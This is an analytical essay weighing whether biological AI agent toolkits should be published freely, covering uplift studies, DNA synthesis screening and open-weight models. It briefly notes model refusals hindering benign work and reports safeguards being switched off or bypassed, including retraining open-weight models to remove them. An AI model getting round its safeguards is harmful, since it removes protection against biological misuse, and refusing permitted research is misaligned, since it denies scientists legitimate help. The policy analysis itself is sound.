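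In Zhang and colleagues' adjusted figures, novices' accuracy was about 5% without a chatbot and just over 17% with one. That is a rise of about 12 percentage points, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. The headline result, that language models made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds, not of correct answers. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so at 5% accuracy they are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. From the same 5% starting point, the interval corresponds to accuracies of about 12% to 27%.

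The effect is large even after this correction. Novices with chatbots did better than those without on seven of the eight benchmarks. They also outscored experts, who could use the internet but not AI, on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Most of the novices with chatbots (89.6%) did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

On the eighth benchmark, the novices without chatbots scored 0.58 and those with them scored 0.53, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper at the start. The explanation is uncertain, since they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. If it is right, much of the chatbot's advantage on that task came from finding the right source and disappeared once both groups had it. A toolkit's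 advantage over pasted documentation could disappear in the same way.

Chatbots working alone often outscored novices using chatbots, so the novices were not getting the chatbots' best performance. A toolkit might narrow this gap by having the agent do the work itself instead of advising a person who may misunderstand. Zhang and colleagues did not test this. Their study was also limited because participants knew whether they had a chatbot, the available models changed partway through, and all the work took place on computers.

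In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the corresponding laboratory experiment. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together modelled a dual-use workflow. They worked without human guidance, and the models' safety classifiers, which normally block some harmful requests, were off.

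Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The language-model group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest handicap to a substantial benefit.

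The trial cannot rule out that chatbots help in a laboratory, because so few people finished the core sequence that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with language models also tended to get further through the procedures before they stopped. Still, the result is far less dramatic than that of the computer-based study. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

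Some of the failures came from bad advice. The models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials on a task that required sequence analysis. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis of the transcripts published in November, concluded that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. It also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

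A toolkit might have corrected some of those errors by looking up sequences in a database and checking them with software. Hong and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply once developers add tools to a language model, and they mention Biomni as a system that could reduce such mistakes. But if newer chatbots give the right advice without tools, a toolkit would have fewer errors to correct. Only a trial that tests chatbots with and without the toolkit could separate its effect from that of newer chatbots.

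### Agents compared with experts

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi et al., 2026) tested eight AI models as agents, ten times each, on three molecular biology tasks that also required programming, and compared them with human specialists. The specialists had a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, spent 175 hours on the tasks in total and could not use AI. Every model beat the median specialist on the tasks it agreed to do, although several models refused all or most attempts at one dual-use task.

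The experts averaged 0.20 out of 1 on writing instructions for a common laboratory robot, while the models averaged between 0.51 and 1.00. The experts' low scores are partly due to the format. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that biologists would normally do some of this work with dedicated design software or by hand, and that several experts lost marks through coding errors. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task.

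The agents already had programming tools, and for some tasks a simulator and web search. The scores therefore show how well an agent does with suitable software installed, but not how much worse it would do without the software or without instructions for using it. Agents may sometimes manage without the instructions. When Liu and colleagues tried a model's scripts on a real robot, the model often got the robot's commands wrong at first, but it consistently fixed these mistakes in one attempt after seeing the error message. A skill that listed the correct commands would have saved a little time but probably would not have changed the outcome. Problems are harder for an agent to notice when the software reports no error. For example, when OpenFold3 returned a low-confidence structure without an alignment, an agent would have had to check the confidence score to notice the problem.

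### Agents selecting and operating biological tools

RAND's study, published on June 25, 2026, comes closest to testing what toolkits are meant to support. Lee and colleagues tested whether agents based on seven models could choose a suitable biological tool and operate it. On plain questions about which tool performs a given function, many models scored about 80%. When the questions described a realistic research scenario, scores fell to roughly 30% to 70%. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

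In the operating test, the agents used two specialised biological tools. They generally took sensible approaches and often succeeded, but few were consistently reliable. Many failures each came from a single mistake in handling data, and Lee and colleagues thought minor corrections from a person could have made the agents much more dependable. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* likewise described agents as able to use AI protein-design tools, but inconsistently.

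Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in the prompt, and more detail did not reliably improve the results. In one case, many models did worse as the prompt grew longer, probably because the added facts were unrelated to the agents' mistakes. Skills mostly contain practical instructions for using the tools. The RAND result gives some reason to think these instructions would help more than extra biology, but the study did not test this.

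The experiment does not establish how much, if anything, a toolkit adds. Lee and colleagues had already downloaded the tools and installed the supporting software, which is some of the work a toolkit makes easier. They gave each agent one prompt and no follow-up, had no human baseline, and did not test agents built specially for biology.

### The comparison that is missing

The table sorts the studies by what each one compared.

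| Comparison | Study | Overall result | Measures toolkit uplift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot against internet, on computers | Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% | No |
| Chatbot against internet, in a laboratory | Hong and colleagues | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% with internet only | No |
| Agent against expert | Liu and colleagues | Agents beat the median expert on tasks they did not refuse | No |
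| Agent with installed tools, no comparison group | Lee and colleagues | Good at naming tools, less reliable at operating them | No |
| Skills against no skills, ordinary tasks | NVIDIA | Correctness rose from 60% to 100% | Only if the unaided agent had the documentation |
| Skills against no skills, ordinary tasks | Li and colleagues | Success rose from 33.9% to 50.5% | Partly; the tasks favour skills |
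| Skills against documentation, ordinary tasks | K-Dense | Little difference on single requests; large gains for the weakest model on a longer workflow | Yes, for ordinary tasks |

As of early December 2026, no public study appears to have tested a published toolkit's effect on misuse-relevant tasks. The biosecurity studies did not compare agents with and without a toolkit, and the toolkit studies used ordinary tasks.

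A method for measuring what a toolkit adds already exists. NVIDIA's *What Are Agent Skills?* advises developers to run the same task with and without a skill to measure its "real uplift", and NVIDIA has released an open-source program, SkillEvaluator, that makes this comparison. The computing would not cost much, since K-Dense's single-request runs averaged 57 cents or less in every condition. It is harder to write tasks that resemble dangerous work closely enough to be informative without being dangerous themselves, and to decide how much of the result to publish.

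A useful study would compare agents given the toolkit with agents given the ordinary documentation. It would include longer workflows and at least one open-weight model, where existing evidence suggests the gains are largest. It would also need human novices, because an agent's score does not show whether a person could direct the work or recognise a bad result. Developers may have run such tests privately, but NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic do not report any in their launch announcements.

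## The case for publishing toolkits freely

Nobody has publicly measured how much a published toolkit would help someone cause harm, so supporters of free publication have to argue from other evidence. Their argument has five premises:

1. Free toolkits speed up useful research, and small or poorly funded laboratories gain most.
2. The parts are already public, so packaging them adds little risk.
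3. People can inspect, correct and reproduce open code.
4. The people who build vaccines, diagnostics and disease surveillance need the same tools.
5. Safeguards work better at other points, above all where companies turn digital sequences into physical DNA.

Different people hold different premises in the case for free publication. For example, several of the strongest supporters of DNA screening treat it as one safeguard among many and do not offer it as a reason to publish.

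### 1. Free toolkits speed up useful research

NVIDIA makes the boldest version of this claim. According to its launch announcement, agents can cut the screening of possible drug molecules "from days to minutes." Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said the company's tools and a good language model together give agents "the skills of a PhD research assistant and the speed of a supercomputer." David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and whose institute works with NVIDIA, said, more modestly, that the value of a protein-design tool depends on how efficiently scientists can access it.

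The documented results are narrower. The announcement gives only one measured gain from a research partner, which is that RosettaFold3, a model from Baker's institute, runs twice as fast as its predecessor. That gain came from work on the model itself, so a laboratory could benefit from it without any skills or connectors. NVIDIA names no study or laboratory to support the "days to minutes" claim. The best evidence for the packaging is still the tests in which agents with skills completed more steps of ordinary computing tasks, but none of those tests measured whether a research group finished a project sooner.

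Small laboratories could plausibly gain the most. A laboratory of three people usually can't hire a bioinformatician to install programs and connect them, as a drug company can. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that cuts to research funding have left some American academic laboratories able to continue existing work but not to start anything new. But most of the users NVIDIA named at launch were companies, including the drugmaker Eli Lilly, and the announcement contains no results from small laboratories, so for now this half of the premise is a reasonable prediction.

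An opponent could accept these arguments and still object that researchers only need access to the toolkits, which doesn't require publishing them. A free hosted service would save a small laboratory just as much installation work, and the provider could still cut off a user who seemed dangerous. OpenAI already sponsors access to GPT-Rosalind for academic groups that apply.

Supporters of openness reply that someone then has to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist, and will sometimes decide wrongly. Teran's interviewees said that chatbot safeguards often hinder benevolent work. A provider can also raise its prices or withdraw a service halfway through a project. The reply is convincing for groups that need to alter the software or run it thousands of times on private data, but weaker for a student who wants one protein structure, which a hosted service can provide.

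### 2. The parts are already public

One argument for free publication is that anyone planning harm could have downloaded the parts already, so a folder explaining how they fit together gives that person very little. None of the three large publishers made this argument at launch, but NVIDIA supplied most of its factual basis by describing its toolkit as more than a decade's worth of its libraries, tools and open models. Horsman made a similar point about Claude's protein designs, commenting that Claude had coordinated models that designers already use every day.

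The objection is that fitting the tools together was hard, and that this difficulty kept people out. NVIDIA concedes much of this in the same announcement, saying that a general-purpose agent "can struggle to navigate scientific workflows efficiently" because it has to work out the right tools, inputs and outputs for itself. A publisher that promotes a package to researchers as transforming their work can't easily claim that it changes nothing for everyone else.

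One reply is that general coding agents had already lowered the barrier to using biological tools. Teran reports that by early 2026, agents such as Claude Code and Codex had made the code of these tools more accessible than specialised scientific agents had in mid-2025. This fits K-Dense's tests, in which pasted documentation worked about as well as skills on single requests.

A second reply is that a toolkit can bring a large benefit with little risk. If it saves 10,000 competent researchers ten hours each, science gains 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, even if none of them can do anything they couldn't do before. The risk rises mainly when the toolkit lets someone succeed who would otherwise have failed, and only if that person can also manage the laboratory work.

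Both replies are strongest for the best closed chatbots and weaker for open-weight models, which gained a good deal from skills in Li and colleagues' tests and which no provider supervises. The "already public" argument also gets weaker with repeated use if a developer compares each new package only with what was public the day before, because last month's package is then part of the baseline. Ten releases that each add very little by this standard could together add a lot. A developer who relies on the argument should therefore also compare the release with what people could do a year or two earlier.

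### 3. Open code can be inspected, corrected and reproduced

Scientists' complaints about IsoDDE, a set of unpublished models, show what they lose when a developer keeps its methods private. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced IsoDDE in a 27-page technical report on February 10, 2026. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* describes the reaction. According to the company, IsoDDE beat both the open model Boltz-2 and slower physics-based methods at predicting how strongly a possible drug binds to a protein. DeepMind had described its AlphaFold systems in detail in journals and made them accessible to other researchers, but Isomorphic kept IsoDDE to itself and said it had no plans to reveal how it works.

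Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called IsoDDE a major advance but complained that "we know nothing of the details." Diego del Alamo of Takeda Pharmaceuticals noted that Isomorphic had tried to obtain private data from drug companies, so outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from better data. Gabriele Corso, who helped to develop Boltz-2, doubted that private data was essential. If IsoDDE and its training data were open, other groups could test this by retraining the model without the disputed data. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, credited a combination of computing power, data and algorithms. He added that the company had built other versions for itself and its partners, which even a perfect check of the published figures would not cover.

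Publishing a toolkit lets other people test and correct it. Because NVIDIA had published its skills, K-Dense could test which files in one of them mattered. A user who finds a wrong web address or contradictory advice in a skill can correct it in minutes. However, open instructions do not make the whole system reproducible. If the chatbot runs on a company's servers, the same skill may produce a different analysis after the company updates it.

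The main objection is that a developer can allow inspection without publishing everything, by showing sensitive material to chosen reviewers and publishing the rest. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) presents its methods and results but withholds the underlying data as a potential information hazard. Researchers can apply for the data through IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Teran adds that keeping a model private may prevent some misuse but also makes it harder for governments to know what the model can do.

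Supporters of openness can reply that a dataset which a few specialists need is a poor guide to software that thousands of people use. Ordinary users find faults that a panel of reviewers would miss, because they try the software on so many different problems. Secrecy may also gain only a little time. Corso called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match — but also to pass." (Corso's company, Boltz, has since put two of its own newer models behind a paid service.)

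The Isomorphic case is good evidence that secrecy slows other scientists. It is much weaker evidence about misuse, because the company's stated business is drug development and it did not present IsoDDE's secrecy as a safety measure.

### 4. Defenders need the same tools

Edward You worked on biosecurity at the FBI and helped prepare the first federal guidance on DNA screening. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he argues that AI's potential to provide more solutions deserves at least as much attention as its threats. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* gives two examples. Designed proteins can capture a biological agent from a sample so that a test can detect it, and they might become treatments because they can attach to the surface of a virus. Research groups have already made such proteins against two common respiratory viruses.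 The paper also warns that protein-design models could help people design harmful proteins, so choosing a different model can't separate the defensive uses from the dangerous ones.

Some defensive gains have already arrived, more in paperwork than in protein design. To vet a DNA customer by hand, a reviewer has to check publication records, affiliations and sanctions lists. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a guide from the think tank Institute for Progress, cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of vetting from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer and was at least as accurate as a human reviewer.

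The strongest objection is that publication gives attackers and defenders the tools on the same day, but a defender's design protects nobody until it has been tested, approved, manufactured and delivered. IFP notes that even the COVID-19 vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. Open tools could speed up vaccine design without shortening most of that wait. Opponents can also point out that vaccine developers and public-health laboratories are easy to identify, so a provider could give them access without giving it to everybody.

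The delay is less of a problem for software defences, which can spread quickly when they are free. IBBIS publishes an open-source screening program, the Common Mechanism. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026), experts from four continents contributed to the program, and its developers based it in Switzerland so that it would not seem to belong to any one country's system. A small DNA supplier in a country with no screening rules might well use a free program but would be unlikely to apply to an American company for approval.

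That reply works for surveillance and screening, where many scattered users need fairly ordinary tools, but much less well for the most powerful design models, which fewer defenders need.

### 5. Safeguards work better at other points

IFP's guide makes the best-developed case for putting safeguards at DNA synthesis. It compares synthesis with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising. An order for DNA identifies both the customer and the sequence, whereas a publisher learns almost nothing from a download about what the user intends. Suppliers are also concentrated, with around 70% of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA based in the United States, China and the European Union. This supports publishing toolkits freely only if screening DNA orders works well enough for publishers to rely on it.

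The American policy of November 5, 2026 is the strongest rule so far. NTI says certified suppliers must report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will set the standards and test whether screening works. New benchtop synthesisers, which print DNA inside a laboratory, must refuse any job that a verified screening program has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

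The policy still leaves large gaps. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so the policy does not cover it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of Science magazine's reporting, gives the views of three American specialists. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT also approved but called some of the key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines do not cover the many machines already in use.

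Only Congress can extend the requirement to every American supplier. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bipartisan bill, S. 3741, early in 2026, and the House version is H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Legislators in California and New York have introduced state bills, but a signatory of the open letter described below argued in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, published in The Scientist, that a patchwork of state rules would be easy to get around.

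Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the position elsewhere:

| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who must screen or buy screened DNA |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Federal policy, in full force from October 2027; bills pending | Recipients of federal life-science funding and the suppliers they use |
| European Union | Proposed law with fines of up to 5% of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 | Nobody yet; every seller and manufacturer if it passes |
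| United Kingdom | Guidance since October 2024 | Nobody; the guidance is voluntary |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled by a dispute over genetic modification | Nobody yet |
| China | No national rule; some large suppliers have joined an industry screening consortium | Nobody |

France regulates both dangerous organisms and synthetic DNA from them, but has not told suppliers how to screen for that DNA, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known DNA suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. More suppliers probably screen, since a company can do so without advertising it.

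In an open letter on June 4, 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called on Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for nucleic acid synthesis. NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories at publication. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) has the letter's text and a longer list of signatories, including Baker, executives of DNA manufacturers, and Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*. The policy head of EleutherAI, a group known for publishing open-weight models, also signed.

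People with very different views of AI could sign the letter because it takes no position on how dangerous AI is. The signatories call the evidence on present threats "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI." They don't argue that screening makes it safe to publish toolkits or models. Supporters of openness can cite the letter as evidence that screening is valuable, but not as an endorsement of publishing toolkits freely.

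Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening programs that their developers had recently upgraded to recognise AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern. Two performed well without further changes, even on sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, the minimum in the American policy. A third missed too many sequences of concern and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, but newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides, the programs scored between about 0.5 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect sorting and 0 is no better than chance.

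These results are encouraging, but the test used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four programs had caught in an earlier, easier test. It therefore does not show how often the programs miss sequences that they missed before. Several of the authors also work for companies that sell DNA or screening software. The authors expect programs that look for similarity to known sequences to become less effective as design models improve, and say that no replacement that judges a sequence by its function is ready for use.

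The most damaging objection to relying on screening comes from the people who proposed the strategy in IFP's guide. A day after the White House published its policy, Monrad and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that advances in agentic AI may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further repairs. They remain optimistic about those repairs, but say they would give screening a lower priority if it became less robust. If better agents weaken screening, a publisher can't assume it will remain effective whatever anyone releases.

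IFP answers doubts about coverage by arguing that screening can work before every supplier takes part. A would-be attacker who can't tell which companies screen risks an investigation with every order. IFP compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter for tracing stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. The comparison overstates the benefit of partial screening, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, while someone buying DNA may need only one careless supplier. Even in IFP's own model, raising coverage from 10% to 20% of suppliers achieves almost nothing, and the benefit grows quickly only above 50% to 60%.

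IFP therefore aims for more than 80% by 2030. A developer that publishes a toolkit in 2026 would be relying on protection that may not exist for several years. Even then, DNA screening would not cover every route to harm. Gronvall calls it one tool among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness. Zakaria and colleagues list the governance of AI design tools among the other layers of defence, so they see screening as adding to controls on those tools rather than replacing them.

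### Which components the premises cover

Faster research and open inspection are reasons to publish almost any component. They apply to a powerful design model at least as much as to a database connector, since the model can save more work and its errors are harder to spot. But both reasons concern only the benefits, so a developer could accept them and still decide a particular release is too dangerous.

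The other three premises support free publication mainly for low-risk components. The parts of a simple lookup or a standard sequencing workflow are public and easy to combine, unlike those of a new biological model or a difficult workflow that few people could assemble. Defenders around the world need sequencing and surveillance tools, and it would be hard to approve each user individually. Fewer groups need the most capable design models, so a provider could realistically check each group.

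The case for relying on DNA screening also depends on which component is being released. Zakaria and colleagues distinguish structure-prediction models, which mostly help people understand existing biology, from generative models, whose new sequences can be harder for current screening to recognise. A publisher can rely on screening with some confidence when releasing instructions for AlphaFold, but much less when releasing a new generative model. That could change if most suppliers begin to screen and if screening software can assess a sequence by its function.

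## The case for holding toolkits back

Holding a toolkit back can mean delaying it, giving it only to approved users or never releasing it. People who favour this have no direct measurements of misuse to rely on, just as people who favour free publication have none. Their case rests on five premises:

1. An agent and a biological tool can create risks together that neither creates alone.
2. A toolkit that works with any harness also works with open-weight chatbots, which no provider supervises.
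3. The worst outcomes are rare but so large that a small added probability can outweigh ordinary benefits.
4. Publication is hard to undo.
5. When many developers decide separately, the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

Each premise has its own critics, and sceptics also object more generally that biology is much harder in a laboratory than on a computer.

### 1. An agent and a biological tool can be riskier together

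*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, says that biosecurity specialists at first sorted the risks of AI into two groups. Chatbots "raise the floor" by making dual-use knowledge easier for novices to get, and biological models "raise the ceiling" by extending what experts can do. An agent that operates a biological model could do both.

The Frontier Model Forum argued in a July 2026 brief on this combination that a chatbot and a biological model may together have abilities that separate tests would miss. In the myoglobin example, neither OpenFold3 nor the chatbot could have met the student's request alone.

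The Forum sorts the resulting risks by who is involved. Lower barriers to entry mainly concern novices, who can let an agent choose and operate a tool. The Forum expects that agents may soon coordinate several tools through planning, analysis and repeated improvement. It also warns that agents may be able to rebuild part of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, which would weaken any policy that relies on restricting the tool.

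The Forum's other category, greater possible harm, mainly concerns experts, who could use agents to chain specialised tools together and search far more candidate designs than a person could review.

The brief concentrates on tools that contribute to design, engineering or experimental planning, and largely sets aside those for classification, interpretation and quality control. That focus would include NVIDIA's skills for designing proteins that bind to a target, but not Anthropic's first skill, which checks the quality of sequencing data.

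Critics can point out that the brief is preliminary. The Forum drew on conversations with experts, many of them at its member companies, and reported no experiments. There is still little direct evidence about the combination. After their tests of tool use, Lee and colleagues called for separate tests of whether agents can design anything with the tools. In October, EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found that models were better at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA routinely used in laboratories) from start to finish.

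Supporters of holding toolkits back can reply that agents improve quickly, and that a developer who tests each part separately would not notice when the combination began to work. This is a good reason to test a toolkit with a capable chatbot before publishing it, but a weaker reason to withhold one that has passed such a test. The Forum does not call for withholding toolkits, though it suggests that developers might start with trusted users and defensive projects before widening access.

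### 2. Toolkits also work with unsupervised chatbots

NVIDIA's skills work with any harness, so a user can pair them with an open-weight chatbot on a private computer. The Forum considers its concerns more serious in that case, because users can retrain or modify an open-weight model to bypass its safeguards.

Supervision by a provider catches some worrying projects. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that between December and August, Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic called the cases evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude" but of research efforts linked to states that routinely evade its access controls. Supervision can therefore be evaded, but if the same people had used an open-weight chatbot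 on their own computers, Anthropic would have had nothing to detect.

Open-weight chatbots were only a few months behind the best closed ones in late 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a general index. On December 3, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have had private models with those scores earlier.

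The gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average gap of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, but six to seven months for cybersecurity in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public test questions and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because some models had seen the public questions in training. None of these figures measures biology, where the gap could be larger or smaller.

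Supporters of publication can answer that the risk comes from the open-weight chatbot, and that keeping a folder of instructions private does nothing to reduce it. The short gap strengthens their answer. By Raschka's method, no public closed model matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score before September, so Kimi outscores every Claude model that K-Dense tested in June. The strongest of those Claude models already handled most single requests unaided. If general scores carry over to biological tools, the best open-weight chatbot already needs little help with simple requests, and withholding a simple skill protects very little.

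However, most people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home. They would have to use a smaller model or rent computers, which leaves an account and a payment record. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models within a year, so a person working entirely in private might be up to a year behind. Smaller models may also gain more from a toolkit, as the weakest model did in K-Dense's four-stage workflow. The open-weight argument is therefore much stronger for a toolkit that guides long workflows than for one that explains how to query a database.

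### 3. A small chance of a very large harm

An invented example shows the arithmetic behind this premise. Suppose a toolkit brings forward by one month a medicine that saves 1,000 lives a year, a benefit of about 83 lives. Suppose also that the worst misuse of the toolkit would kill 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people. On expected value alone, the developer should publish only if:

*expected benefit > added probability of the catastrophe × size of the catastrophe*

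Dividing 83 by 80 million gives a break-even probability of roughly one in a million. A developer who is 99.999% sure that publication would not cause the catastrophe still accepts a one in 100,000 chance that it would, which is about ten times too high.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws on forecasts of pandemics that kill more than 1% of people. The subject experts' forecasts implied that the yearly risk from engineered pandemics would be 0.17 percentage points higher in 2030–2050 than in 2023–2030, or nearly double the earlier risk. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, also expected a rise, and both groups expected the risk to fall after 2050. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* considers human extinction. It estimates that reducing this risk would cost between ten cents and tens of dollars per year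 of life saved, but only if the lives of future generations are counted. It does not recommend moving all health spending to such risks.

The argument's weakness is that nobody knows the added probability. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* explains that deliberate attacks are hard to forecast because there is little historical data, future attackers may not resemble past ones, and outsiders cannot easily judge anyone's intent or ability. In the example, an added probability of one in a million means an expected loss of 80 lives, while one in a billion means less than a tenth of a life. If the result depends this much on a guess, the same reasoning could justify restricting almost anything, including search engines.

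Bettelheim and Owens cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. This shows that the worry is widespread among security specialists, but it doesn't measure how much the risk increases, and the question was about AI in general rather than these toolkits.

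Supporters of caution can reply that expected value is not all that matters. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* argues that there may be moral reasons to avoid grave risks to public health beyond their effect on expected value. It describes two societies that are identical except that meteors surround one of them and might destroy it by chance at any moment. Many people would consider the safer society better, even if its members never knew the difference. A developer who shares that intuition would demand a wider margin than one in a million.

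The same reasoning can also favour publication, because natural pandemics are rare and enormous too. The subject experts' forecasts imply a natural risk of about 0.14% a year before 2030, not far below the engineered risk. If withholding a toolkit slowed the development of vaccines or tests, it would add to that risk. The reasoning is therefore most persuasive as a case for withholding tools that would do little for defence, and much less persuasive for surveillance and diagnostic tools.

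### 4. Publication is hard to undo

A developer who is unsure about publishing a toolkit has reason to wait, because they cannot recall other people's copies once it is out. Researchers go without the toolkit during the delay, so waiting makes most sense when the developer expects to learn something in the meantime, such as the result of a test.

### 5. The most optimistic developer decides for everybody

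*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when any one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates, with some error, whether the step would do more good than harm. If the step is harmful, most members may see this and hold back, but a single member who is too optimistic can still take it. This is the unilateralist's curse. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

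If *N* developers could each publish a harmful toolkit, and each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it safe, then:

*chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N*

If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is therefore about 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each developer's chance of error would have to be about 1%.

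The calculation assumes that the toolkit is harmful, so it cannot be used to decide whether a toolkit is harmful. It also assumes that all ten developers have the same error rate, that each follows its own judgement, and that their errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same flawed safety test, they would all reach the same verdict, and the chance of publication would stay at 10%. Real developers read many of the same studies, so with this error rate the chance is probably between 10% and 65%. But Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, whereas toolkit publishers also want customers. If commercial pressure raised each developer's error rate to 20%, and errors were independent, the chance would be 89%.

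Bostrom and colleagues suggest that developers could share their evidence, take a vote or follow a common rule. They add that a developer that cannot consult the others can still set a stricter standard by imagining that it is the most optimistic of the group and asking whether it would still publish. Biologists have coordinated before, in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

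One objection is that many people in history were right to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might not have done good overall if everyone had followed it in the past. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a response to their paper, argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and that anyone who wants caution should point to a specific harm. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the curse may have done some good when scholars were too deferential, but that modern science rewards originality and being first. That answer applies fairly well to toolkits, since companies also compete to release first.

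Giving each reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem, because good toolkits get blocked. If each of ten reviewers independently had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a good toolkit dangerous, at least one would block it about 65% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues' argument supports group decisions but not individual vetoes.

The other objection is that one publisher's restraint achieves little if others publish. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. Of those assessed in detail and classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. The formula also supports this objection, because if one of the ten developers promises never to publish, the chance that any of them does falls only from 65% to 61%.

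With two developers, however, the same promise cuts the chance from 19% to 10%. Restraint therefore matters most when few others could make the same thing. Hundreds of groups could write a skill for a public database, but far fewer could build a new design model and the instructions for using it well. A large company's restraint may also matter more than the formula suggests, because other developers may copy its policy and its package would probably have reached more people.

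### Materials, skill and laboratories

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, December 2024) makes a careful version of the sceptics' case. It reviews studies comparing people who planned harmful projects using a chatbot and the internet with people who used the internet alone. Neither a RAND study of 45 people nor an OpenAI study of 100 found a statistically significant advantage for those with the chatbot.

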